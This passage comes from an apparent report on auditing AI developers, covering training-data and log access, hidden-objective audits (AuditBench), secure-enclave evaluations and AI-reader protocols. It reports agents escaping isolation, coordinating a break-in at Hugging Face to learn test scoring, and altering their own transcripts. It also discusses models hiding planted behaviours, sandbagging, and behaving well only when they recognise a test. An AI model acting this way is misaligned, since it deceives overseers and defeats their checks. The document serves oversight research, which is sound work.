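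### Training data

Some violations are in the training data itself. If a developer trains on pirated books but keeps its model from reciting them, the outputs may look like those of a model whose developer paid for the books. Casper and colleagues note that auditors may need the training data to judge whether the developer respected copyright. They also cite audits of widely used datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. Records of how a model was trained can also help auditors choose what to test, such as particular social biases if the people who supplied training examples came from one narrow group.

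Training data can also help reveal what a model has learned to pursue. In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game, in which teams try to find a flaw that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model, in this case a hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to the API did not.

The result fits the argument for deeper access, but it comes from one model and one unsuccessful team. The API-only team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game can't show which mattered more.

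*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of the same kind, in which the auditor could use model internals but not training data. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring one country. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all 56 not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the investigator, questioned each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour, repeating this 16 times for each set of tools.

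With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Tools that read or altered the model's activations helped on some of the easier models, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations, and one of these activation tools cut overall success to 22.3%. The best tool, which raised success to 58.0%, didn't use the model's internals. It had a second AI model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format.

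A customer's API may not give auditors enough access. Sheshadri and colleagues classify as black-box several techniques that a chat interface may not allow, such as forcing the model to begin its reply with chosen words or having it write the user's next message. A developer that offers only a chat interface can therefore block the most productive tests, even though they don't require access to the model's weights.

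The comparison may also understate how much internals would help a skilled person. Some tools produced useful clues that the investigator failed to use, either because it seldom called on the tool or because it couldn't separate the clues from noise. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the percentages are detection rates. Nobody measured how often the investigator would flag a clean model, so we don't know how well it can tell models with hidden behaviours from clean ones.

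The success of outside testing depends heavily on whether a model states its flaw. In an experiment in *How to train your model organism* (2026) on models with planted biases in clinical reasoning, black-box audits succeeded more often when a model stated its bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. In *AuditBench*, too, the gains from the best outside tools largely disappeared on models trained on example conversations and then given stronger training against disclosing their behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds a caution that applies to all these experiments: results vary with how researchers implant a behaviour, and it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

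### Logs

Even an auditor with the finished model and all its training data would miss violations that happen while the developer uses its models internally. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented example. From the break-in alone, an outsider could learn that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and step-by-step reasoning, all from inside OpenAI.

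The records showed that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been in contact, and that about 700 of them took part in the break-in. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored, not to steal its answers. The agents' reasoning also showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in anyway. Many of those looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible to complete.

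These findings matter for an audit because the break-in would look much the same whether it came from a company with sound controls and one faulty agent or from a company whose agents could coordinate unnoticed. Only the company's records can confirm a claim that its agents run in isolation.

METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though always on a small scale. Logs can therefore mislead an auditor even when the developer shares them honestly.

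The investigators spent six days on site instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to provide fuller transcripts after they had reported gaps. A small part of the relevant activity was still missing, and there was so much material that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents it describes as often unreliable. The work used roughly $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI supplied. Few auditors could afford that themselves, and access to logs is less useful without the computing power to analyze them.

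OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report. METR's private report contained over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise in the report.

Logs of an incident show what happened more clearly than why it happened. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. That could take weeks or months. Goyal and colleagues point out that the investigators at OpenAI couldn't query the main model involved. Earlier incidents during training were also outside the investigators' remit.

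### When testing behaviour is enough

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws increasingly call for evidence that something is absent, such as a hidden objective, and that behavioural tests can't supply it. A model that conceals such an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model without one. As long as the concealment holds, auditors can't tell the two apart by asking better questions.

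One paper compares the access that 21 laws and other governance documents assume with the access that outside evaluators routinely get. It examines seven of the documents in detail, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, and for each of the seven there was at least one kind of claim that evaluators could not verify. The comparison uses the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025 as its benchmark, so it leaves out the employee-like access that companies promised in September 2026.

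Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as those about bias, robustness or the presence of a capability. The fairness results of Goyal and colleagues support this for bias, provided the answers are genuine. Showing that a capability is absent is harder, because a model may deliberately underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a blind test of whether auditors can spot this. The test had only ten models and one auditing team, too few to give reliable detection rates, and several techniques looked promising only after it ended, when the researchers already knew which models were underperforming.

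Their argument applies most strongly to a model that conceals its behaviour perfectly. The models in *AuditBench* were trained not to admit their hidden behaviours, but the best tool still exposed them in 58% of runs. When concealment is imperfect, an auditor can therefore use behavioural tests to help distinguish models that are hiding something from those that are not. But the violations these tests miss are likely to be the best-concealed ones, and a clean result is only weak evidence that those are absent.

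Internal evidence is less certain to close the gap. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes on activations caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies with a 1% false alarm rate. In the experiments of Goyal and colleagues, similarly accurate probes lost most of their advantage on unfamiliar lies. Seth and Sankarapu also say that methods for interpreting a model's internals aren't yet mature enough to be relied on alone. For now, access to internals lets an auditor detect some hidden violations, but not all of them.

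The table matches common violations with the evidence that can expose them and the limit most likely to keep it from the auditor.

| Violation | Evidence needed | Limit that blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| A model treats groups of people unequally | Enough queries, and assurance that the answers come from the model customers use | Caps on queries |
| The developer swaps the answers it gives the auditor | Raw scores and activations for the auditor's own queries | Secrecy of model internals |
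| A filter hides dangerous knowledge that the developer claims to have removed | The model without its filter, and permission to fine-tune it | Fear of theft or misuse of the model |
| A model has a hidden objective | Flexible prompting, weights and training data | Chat-only access; secrecy of weights and data |
| A model lies to users | Activations from at least one hidden layer, and examples of similar lies | Secrecy of model internals |
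| The developer trained on prohibited material | The training data and records of where it came from | Personal privacy, licences and trade secrets |
| Agents escape their isolation inside the company | Agents' messages and transcripts, with their reasoning | Protection of code, research and security details |
| The developer ran an undeclared training run | Hardware logs to compare with declared runs | Secrecy about research plans |
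| Managers ignored a warning before release | Decision records and staff interviews | The company's control over documents and interviews |

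## Secure enclaves: testing a model without handing it over

Several of the limits in that table come from fear of theft. A developer won't send its model's weights to an auditor who might lose them, and an auditor with secret test questions doesn't want the developer to see them. One side usually has to accept the risk. If the auditor tests the model through the developer's API, the questions reach the developer's computers in plain text. Developers almost never send out their weights instead. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights so that it could keep its test questions secret.

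A secure enclave lets the two sides run the test without either seeing the other's material. Each sends its material, encrypted, to an isolated part of a computer, which decrypts it, runs the test and releases only what both have agreed to.

### One audit, step by step

Suppose a developer has a secret model and an auditor has 1,000 secret questions about weapons and cyberattacks. They first agree on the software. The developer supplies the code that runs the model, and the auditor supplies the code that submits the questions and scores the replies. To make the two programs work together, each side can give the other a mock version of its model or questions, with the right format but invented contents. Each then reads and approves the other's code. This review is necessary because an enclave guarantees only that the approved code will run. It won't stop that code from sending the questions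 to the developer.

Sometimes the code is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues point out that every program, even a secret one, consists of elementary operations that are not secret, such as adding two lists of numbers. Either side may therefore hide part of its code if a checking tool confirms that the hidden part uses only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The auditor can't read the hidden code but knows that it can't leak the questions.

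One side now rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. Hosting the enclave lets that side switch it off but gives it no other special power. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. The chain of hashes, called the measurement, covers everything from the firmware to the audit program. The chip also creates a temporary key, encrypts the enclave's memory with it, and destroys the key when the enclave stops.

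The chip then signs a report containing the measurement, a public key that the enclave has just generated, and a random number chosen by whoever requested the report. The random number shows that the report is not an old one being replayed. This signed report is called the remote attestation. The chip derives its signing key from secret numbers that its maker burned into it during manufacture, and the key never leaves the chip. The maker publishes a certificate for each chip, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

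The developer and the auditor each check the signature, the random number and the measurement. To find out what the measurement should be, they rebuild the software from its public source code and compute the hashes themselves, or rely on someone they trust to do so. Otherwise, they can tell only that some fixed program is running, not which one.

If everything matches, each side releases its decryption key. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe the exchange in *Attestable Audits*. The developer encrypts the model with its own key, then encrypts that key with the enclave's public key so that only this enclave can decrypt it. The auditor does the same with the questions. Changing one line of the approved software would change the measurement, and neither side would release its key.

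The enclave then decrypts the model and the questions in its protected memory and runs the test. It sends the result to the parties named in the agreement, deletes everything else and shuts down.

Both sides still learn something from the result. An auditor who receives the model's full replies learns as much from them as a paying customer would. A total score alone reveals less about the model, but the auditor then can't investigate an odd result or notice that the marking code has misread some replies. The developer may learn from the scores which topics its model handles badly. That is mostly a benefit, unless the developer can retake the test until its model passes.

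Hiding the questions doesn't prevent this. Trask and colleagues cite *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which found that one developer had tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before a release. The developer was Meta, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Suppose a developer could take the deeper audit from the earlier example three times and submit only its best result, with chance affecting each run independently. A violator would get a serious finding on all three runs only 17% of the time (0.55³), and a compliant developer 0.1% of the time. If the regulator still fined only serious findings, the gap between a violator's chance of being fined and a compliant developer's would shrink from 0.45 to 0.17. The auditor therefore needs a record of every run.

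### What *Attestable Audits* built and what it cost

In the design of Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave posts each result to a public log, together with an attestation that ties it to a particular model and test. They set six security goals:

- **Model verifiability:** the attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code.
- **Audit verifiability:** the result belongs to an approved version of the test.
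- **Confidentiality:** the auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the test data.
- **Transparency:** outsiders can check published hashes of the system, model and test, and can verify how the developers of the system built it.
- **Statelessness:** no trace of one session remains for the next.
- **Output verifiability:** a user can confirm that a reply came from the model that received the published result.

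The last goal is to ensure that the developer sells the same model it submitted for the audit. Even if an enclave runs the test perfectly, the developer might sell a different model afterward.

The researchers built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon cloud service, and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta lets anyone download. These enclaves had no GPU, the chip that normally runs language models, so the researchers ran the model on an ordinary processor (CPU) and compressed it by storing each weight in 4 bits. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks (standard test sets): MMLU, which tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions; ToxicChat, which tests for toxic replies; and a third that compares the model's summaries with reference summaries.

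| | CPU with enclave, compressed model | Same CPU power without enclave, compressed model | GPU without enclave, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens (word pieces) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct knowledge answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

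The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same computation on an unprotected CPU and, by the prices in Schnabl and colleagues' table, about 48 times as much as on a GPU. They report the enclave's cost as 21.7 times the GPU's, but that ratio matches the unprotected CPU's cost relative to the GPU's.

A million-token test would still cost only $58 in the enclave, while the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would cost at least $300,000. The delay is a bigger problem, because a million tokens would take more than six days on that machine, compared with about 80 minutes on the GPU. The researchers expected a version with GPU enclaves to cut the overhead to perhaps five times, but they didn't build one.

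The compressed model scored about the same with and without the enclave, and most of the gap to the last column comes from the compression and a smaller context size. The design lets an enclave compress the developer's model and sign a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. This proves that the smaller model came from the larger one, but not that the two behave alike. If compression weakens a dangerous ability along with the model's other abilities, the audit will make the original model look safer than it is.

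Schnabl and colleagues name other limits. Enclave memory was scarce, and GPU enclaves could not yet combine several GPUs. Once the model is in service, users might extract information about it through their prompts, which the enclave can't prevent. Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, which for this prototype was AWS. Because AWS also runs the data centre, it could break the guarantee alone.

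### Three trials

Researchers have also tested models in GPU enclaves, starting with a 2024 pilot, a year before *Attestable Audits*. The trials differ greatly in how much anyone involved risked losing.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 pilot by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops PySyft, a program for submitting and approving code in such tests. The pilot used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's secret tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so neither the developer nor the auditor owned the machine.

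The pilot mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. Writing, approving and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time. The researcher could see the model's whole design, which would be unacceptable for a commercial model.

In August 2026, two auditors used the method on a model that was actually secret, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, tested it on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and they covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI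 Safety Institute used its own secret prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditors couldn't see Gemini's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or replies. AVERI decrypted and graded the replies from its own test. MINT Research reports that it then gave Google a confidential assessment, mostly in words with a few figures. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the test was possible but not how the model performed.

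Hiding the replies makes it hard for an honest developer to contest a wrong grade. If AVERI had graded a harmless reply as dangerous, Google couldn't have pointed to the mistake without seeing the reply. An audit that leads to fines would need a way to challenge findings, such as review by a second grader whom both sides trust.

In the third trial, an auditor had deeper access to the model and could read and alter its activations inside an enclave. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran the tests, which McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave platform, so they have an interest in its success. The model, GLM-5.1, has about 744 billion parameters and ran on eight GPUs, compared with one for Gemini. It belongs to a family of models that anyone can download, so the trial put no developer's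 secret weights at risk.

| Trial | Model and test | What was really secret | Who ran the machine | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, UK institute and OpenMined, 2024 | GPT-2; five rows of public biology data | Nothing | Microsoft | Time taken |
| AVERI, August 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite; unused AILuminate prompts | Weights, some of the code, prompts and replies | Google | No score |
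| Singapore institute, August 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite; its own prompts on harmful content | Weights, some of the code, prompts and replies | Google | No score |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1; reading and altering activations | No secret weights | Tinfoil | Slowdown of about a third |

None of these trials tested whether the auditor would find a planted violation or how many false alarms it would raise on clean models. They therefore show which audits have become feasible, but not the separation for any of them.

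The extra computing is unlikely to keep auditors from using enclaves. Trask and colleagues put the overhead for Gemini's type of GPU below 5%, relying on figures from its maker, Nvidia. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) cites measurements on the same type of GPU that range from 2.9% when it handles 64 requests at once to 15.4% when it handles them one by one. An auditor with a fixed list of questions can keep the overhead low by sending many together, but one who chooses each question after reading the last reply has to send them one at a time.

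An enclave slows white-box tests more than it slows normal use. With the tool that reads activations attached, GLM-5.1 ran about a third slower inside the enclave than outside it, compared with about 7% slower in normal use. The tool disables a shortcut that lets the GPU replay a long series of instructions. Without the shortcut, the GPU and CPU exchange many more messages, and the enclave has to encrypt each one. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that, in another configuration, disabling the shortcut and attaching the tool made the model 3.5 times slower even without an enclave, and the enclave brought the total to 4.9 times. Most of the slowdown in white-box tests thus comes from the tool, and McCann-Sayles and Verma expect better software to remove some of it.

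Trask and colleagues think the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. They would like attestation to become as simple as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure site. Until then, an enclave audit is better suited to a few important tests than to constant checking.

### How an enclave raises separation

Enclaves can improve an audit by hiding the test questions from the developer, so that the developer can't train its model on them. They can also let the auditor compute on model internals that the developer would never hand over.

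Trask and colleagues read Xu and colleagues (2024), *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, as finding strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. They also cite Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, which found that leaked questions raise a model's score, and more so for larger models. A company may promise not to store an auditor's prompts and still accidentally let some into next year's training data. If that happens at careful and careless companies alike, both get good scores, and auditors can no longer use the test to tell them apart.

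Deliberate cheating is worse, because a violator that recognises the auditor's questions can reduce the API-only audit's separation from 0.15 to zero. If an enclave hides the questions and the violator has no other way to recognise them, separation returns to 0.15 but no higher, because secrecy doesn't improve the questions. An enclave also lets the auditor reuse the questions on the next model, whereas testing through an API may spoil them after one use.

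A model might still recognise a hidden test. Safety questions often have a distinctive style, and a developer can write similar questions and train its model on them. The model could then behave well whenever a prompt looks like a test, even if the developer has never seen that prompt.

Access to internals can raise separation further, because it adds new evidence. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments on swapped answers, raw scores and activations raised separation from zero to at least 0.21. A developer that refuses to send out its weights might allow such a test in an enclave, where approved code reads the activations and only the verdict leaves. In AVERI's test, the enclave protected the prompts, but staff graded only the model's replies, which they could have done through an API.

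Running only approved code also limits the auditor. An auditor who investigates a model by hand keeps changing the plan, and if the developer must approve each change, it can follow the investigation and block awkward questions. The two sides could instead approve a flexible set of tools in advance and limit how much data may leave the enclave. Pour Demain's architecture controls what leaves in this way. But the more freely an auditor can use the tools, the harder it is for the developer to be sure that the results don't reveal its secrets.

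### What a private test does not establish

An attestation can show that a particular program produced a particular number from a particular model, but not that the number measures safety. In the Llama prototype, the compressed model scored 51.4% on the knowledge test, or 57.4% excluding replies that the marking software couldn't read. The hardware would sign either figure. Someone still has to decide whether an unreadable reply counts as a wrong answer, and in a test of dangerous knowledge, counting it as wrong could hide a real ability.

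Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to find. Thousands of people can search a public benchmark for wrong answers and badly worded questions, but only a few can read a secret one. In AVERI's test, the companies that wrote the prompts worked under strict non-disclosure rules, and most members of the MLCommons working groups that defined the hazards didn't see the prompts. Auditors could reduce the problem by letting outside experts review the questions confidentially and by publishing questions after replacing them.

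### When the audited company owns the machine

Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers and don't fully trust the company that owns them. Trask and colleagues describe the resulting guarantee as strong but not absolute, arguing that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break it. An ordinary customer can reasonably doubt that they would bother. But in an audit, the company being audited may own the computers, and it has a much stronger motive to break the guarantee.

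Google owned the data centre and developed the model that AVERI tested. It also provided the service that signed and verified the attestation. The technical report describes two further weaknesses. Running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have taken too much work, so some of Google's code remained hidden and the checking tool couldn't cover all of it. The operating system's source code is open, but nobody outside Google can rebuild an identical copy, because each build includes Google's private signing keys. AVERI knew it couldn't inspect all of the code and accepted the arrangement.

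Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports the narrower claim that Google couldn't see them as long as its own hidden code, system builds and attestation service worked as described. There is no sign that they didn't, but an auditor relying on this has to trust the audited company on the points where the enclave was meant to make trust unnecessary.

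A company that owns a machine can open it. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider couldn't recover readable data even by physically inspecting the memory. Four papers that academic researchers published in 2025 describe attacks that cast doubt on this claim: *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues), *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues), *WireTap* (Seto and colleagues) and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues).

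| Attack | Access required | Cost of equipment | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadRAM* | Usually brief physical access to the server's memory | About $10 | AMD issued a firmware fix |
| *Battering RAM* | Brief physical access to the server's memory | About $50 | Intel and AMD: physical attacks of this kind are out of scope |
| *WireTap* | Physical access to an older type of server | Under $1,000 | Intel: out of scope |
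| *TEE.fail* | Physical access to a current server, and control of its system software | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

*TEE.fail* matters most for audits. It affected the current enclave systems of Intel and AMD, including Intel TDX, which AVERI's test used. The researchers also extracted keys used to sign attestations and showed that such keys could undermine the protection of Nvidia's GPU enclaves. Besides reading secrets, someone with a stolen signing key can forge an attestation for a test that never ran in an enclave.

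An auditor can easily enforce a software fix, because the attestation includes the firmware version and the auditor can reject any machine that lacks the fix. This doesn't work for flaws that have no fix. The vendors' position makes sense for their usual customers, since a large cloud company guards its data centres and has little reason to attack its own customers, but it doesn't help an auditor when the developer under audit controls the data centre. The equipment for an attack also costs almost nothing compared with what a developer could save by cheating. The skill and secrecy required, and the need to keep the employees involved silent, are likely to be greater obstacles.

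### How much forgery an audit can survive

Let q be the probability that a violator succeeds in forging a clean result. If the forgery fails, the auditor detects the violation with probability d, as before. If it succeeds, suppose that the forged result leads to a fine just as often as a compliant developer's result does, with probability f. The violator's overall chance of a fine is (1 − q)d + qf. Subtracting the compliant developer's chance, f, gives

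separation with forgery = (1 − q)(d − f) = (1 − q)s

With q = 0.2, the deeper audit's separation falls from 0.45 to 0.36. It would fall slightly further if forged results led to fines even less often than honest ones. The audit would still deter the $10 million violation with much more forgery, since separation stays above the required 0.20 until q reaches about 0.56.

But an average q can mislead. Suppose one violator in five can forge every result and the others can't forge any. Average separation is again 0.36, but separation is zero for the violators that can forge results, so no fine will deter them. Large developers that own data centres and employ hardware engineers probably have the highest q, and they also build many of the models that regulators worry about most.

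The most direct remedy is to have an independent company host the enclave, so that the developer can't secretly open the machine. The 2024 pilot was better protected in this respect than the Gemini tests, although it involved nothing that needed protecting. The auditor would also have to record which chips are in the building and accept attestations only from those. Otherwise, a developer could extract a signing key from one of its own chips and use it to fake a report from the neutral site. Hosting the enclave elsewhere shifts some risk to the developer, because its encrypted weights are then stored in someone else's building.

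When the developer won't let its weights leave, the auditor can make tampering easier to notice, for example with seals, cameras and surprise inspections of the machine. These measures needn't catch every attempt. Suppose every failed forgery leaves traces and the regulator treats them as a failed audit. If a forgery works with probability q, and a violator whose forgery works is still fined with probability f, then a violator that attempts one gets fined with probability (1 − q) + qf. In the example, where f is 0.10 and an ordinary violator gets fined 55% of the time, attempting a forgery lowers the chance of a fine only if it works more than half the time.

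Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several vendors, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. If a violator had to forge two results, with an independent 20% chance of success at each, it would succeed 4% of the time and separation would be 0.43. But the model and the questions would sit on two machines, and a leak from either would expose them. If each machine had an independent 20% chance of leaking, the risk of exposure would rise from 20% to 36%.

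The two chances are also unlikely to be independent. *TEE.fail* worked against both Intel and AMD, and a developer that owns both machines can open one as easily as the other. Putting the second machine in a building the developer doesn't control would probably help more than buying it from a different vendor.

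## AI readers that report on private records without revealing them

All the enclave tests so far used questions that the auditor had written beforehand and knew how to mark. Many audit questions can't be prepared and marked this way. Suppose a rule requires a company to disconnect an AI agent within an hour of noticing that it has gone outside its task. Only the incident reports show whether staff followed the rule, and each describes a different incident in different words. Somebody has to read them, but the company may not want to show them to a human auditor.

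An enclave can run any program, including a language model that reads the reports and releases only a short answer. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) describe a regulator that wants to check whether a business stores customers' data safely. The regulator and the business agree on a model and a prompt, the model examines the business's code and database, and the system can output only YES or NO. Shumailov and colleagues concede that this is weaker than a cryptographic guarantee, because nobody can prove that a model will correctly interpret a question written in ordinary language.

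### Agentic Witnessing

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, April 2026) turns the idea into a full protocol. The reader, a language-model agent in an enclave, stands between the developer's records and the auditor.

1. The developer signs a ticket that limits how many questions the auditor may ask (40, for example) and how often the reader may consult the records for each one (50, for example).
2. The developer starts the reader. The enclave's attestation covers the ticket as well as the reader's code, so both sides can check the limits too.
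3. The developer computes a hash of every file and sends the reader a signed list of the hashes.
4. The auditor sends a question. The reader lists, searches and opens files until it reaches an answer, and it stops the audit if a file doesn't match its hash.
5. The reader returns true, false, unsure or error. A fixed filter blocks any other reply.

The developer's computer and the reader both keep a running hash of their exchange. Each new hash covers the latest request and reply and the previous hash, so nobody can later alter one step without changing every hash after it. The developer signs each answer along with the current hash. The reader then signs a certificate that ties the answer and hash to the question, and the auditor keeps the certificate. At the end, the reader writes a full account of its reasoning and encrypts it so only the developer can read it.

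The auditor may ask any question that one of the four replies can answer. A second AI agent, working for the auditor, splits a broad question into narrow ones, chooses each based on earlier answers, and combines the replies into a verdict.

Rowstron tested the system on 21 computer-science papers with public code, treating the code as private. Each audit covered five questions: whether the code implements the paper, whether there is good evidence that it produced the results, whether it is complete and tested, whether it is production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography is correct. An audit took 20 to 85 minutes and used 23 to 54 true-or-false questions.

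The system found that the code implemented the paper in 18 cases, partly did so in two and didn't in one. For 19 papers, it found good evidence that the code had produced the results. Rowstron checked the five unfavourable answers, and they looked correct. However, a developer accused on the basis of one of them would still have had a good defence, because the system reported that the experiment scripts were missing when the paper refers readers to a different version of the code for reproducing its results.

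When Rowstron repeated the audits with a wrong paper picked at random, all 42 answers to the first two questions were "no". That is an easy test, because code for a different system is hard to mistake for the right code. He came across a subtler case by accident when he audited his own project. The audit found that the code lacked limits on the number of questions, which his draft described but he hadn't yet programmed.

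The other three questions don't depend on the paper, so swapping it should have left those answers unchanged, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. Rowstron puts the share at under 20%, which is correct only as a share of all 105 answers. He thinks the unstable answers were mostly borderline cases.

Some seem to have been plainer mistakes. Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool with full access to the code, disputed 11 answers or the reasons for them, all on these three questions. In one case, the system had reported insecure home-made cryptography in a project where Gemini CLI found only a standard library, used correctly. In another, the system had called a project complete although the source files were empty shells. However, Gemini CLI isn't an independent check, because it used the same underlying model and had access to the system's verdicts.

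The prototype also provided less privacy than the protocol is meant to provide. Rowstron's computer had no enclave, so he imitated one, and the reader relied on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which ran on Google's servers. Google therefore received whatever the reader sent to the model. A small model could do the reading entirely inside the enclave, but Rowstron expects it to reason less well. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) ran models inside a real enclave with a GPU, though these had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pour Demain's enclave trial with GLM-5.1 suggests a far larger open model could do the same job.

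### A plan that both sides sign

*Auditor-in-a-Box: Tools for Third-Party Auditing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that both sides of an audit first sign a plan specifying the inputs, the model, every prompt and piece of code, and the permitted outputs. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, so each side can try an identical copy on practice records before signing.

Agentic Witnessing suits an investigation, in which the auditor chooses each question based on earlier answers, while a signed plan suits a check that the auditor repeats regularly. The post suggests that a human auditor with broad access to the company should first work out what to ask. The auditor would then turn the question into a plan that releases, say, one yes-or-no answer a week, and return periodically to confirm that the plan still covers the company's real systems. The prototype runs example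 plans in a real enclave, but nobody with a motive to break it has tried. In the demonstration version, any visitor can sign in as both parties and see each side's data.

### One question about 1,000 incident reports

Suppose a developer has 1,000 incident reports, and the auditor wants to know whether staff usually disconnected agents within an hour. Under a signed plan, the developer supplies the encrypted reports and a signed list of their hashes. The auditor supplies a definition of a breach and some practice reports with known answers. Both parties approve the model, the prompt, the counting code and the pass mark.

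Inside the enclave, the model marks each report as a breach or not, and ordinary code counts the breaches because code is safer for exact work. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, to check solutions to a graph-colouring puzzle, it was right only 35% of the time, but it wrote correct code for the check more often than that.

The enclave reveals only whether the count is above the pass mark. The hashes show that the developer didn't change any report during the audit, but proving that it handed over every report takes separate evidence.

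### How much the answers can reveal

A yes-or-no answer distinguishes at most two possibilities, so it carries at most one bit of information. With n answers, an auditor can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. To find out which of 1,000 employees had reported a problem, an auditor would need 10 answers, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The first question might be whether the name is in the first half of the staff list. Reconstructing a random 256-bit encryption key would take at least 256 answers.

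| What leaves the enclave | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Whether the count is above the pass mark | 1 bit |
| The count itself, from 0 to 1,000 | Just under 10 bits |
| 40 answers under Agentic Witnessing, with four possible replies | 80 bits |
| A separate yes or no for each of the 1,000 reports | 1,000 bits |

Eighty bits are too few to copy a model's weights or a 256-bit key, but enough to reveal a name, a date or the size of an unreleased model. Rowstron's cap applies to a single session, so four sessions could carry 320 bits. The developer therefore has to limit the total across sessions and across auditors who might share answers. But a tight limit can cut an audit short, since seven of Rowstron's 21 audits used more than 40 questions in all.

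Counting bits doesn't measure how sensitive they are, since a single "yes" could confirm a secret project. A developer will therefore want to approve questions in advance. A signed plan allows this, and Rowstron mentions it as an easy extension, but the developer could then block awkward questions.

Response times can leak information too, if the reader takes longer when it finds more. Rowstron suggests holding every reply for a fixed time, such as 20 minutes. Duddu and He make the model produce the same amount of text every time and then discard the padding. They also study free-text answers, which are much harder to control because a model can paraphrase a secret. They train the model to resist requests for protected details, and a second model checks each answer and rewrites any that reveals them. They report negligible leakage, but they used the same kind of model to check the answers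 and to judge whether paraphrased secrets had leaked, so the judge may have missed the same leaks as the checker.

Questions can also leak to the developer. In Agentic Witnessing, the developer's own server supplies the files, so the developer can see which ones the reader opens, and the final encrypted account lists every question. The hashes prevent the developer from changing files during the audit, but the developer can still prepare for the next audit. For private databases, Duddu and He propose processing every record in the same order whatever the question. The incident-report plan already does this, because the model reads all 1,000 reports.

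### When the reader is wrong

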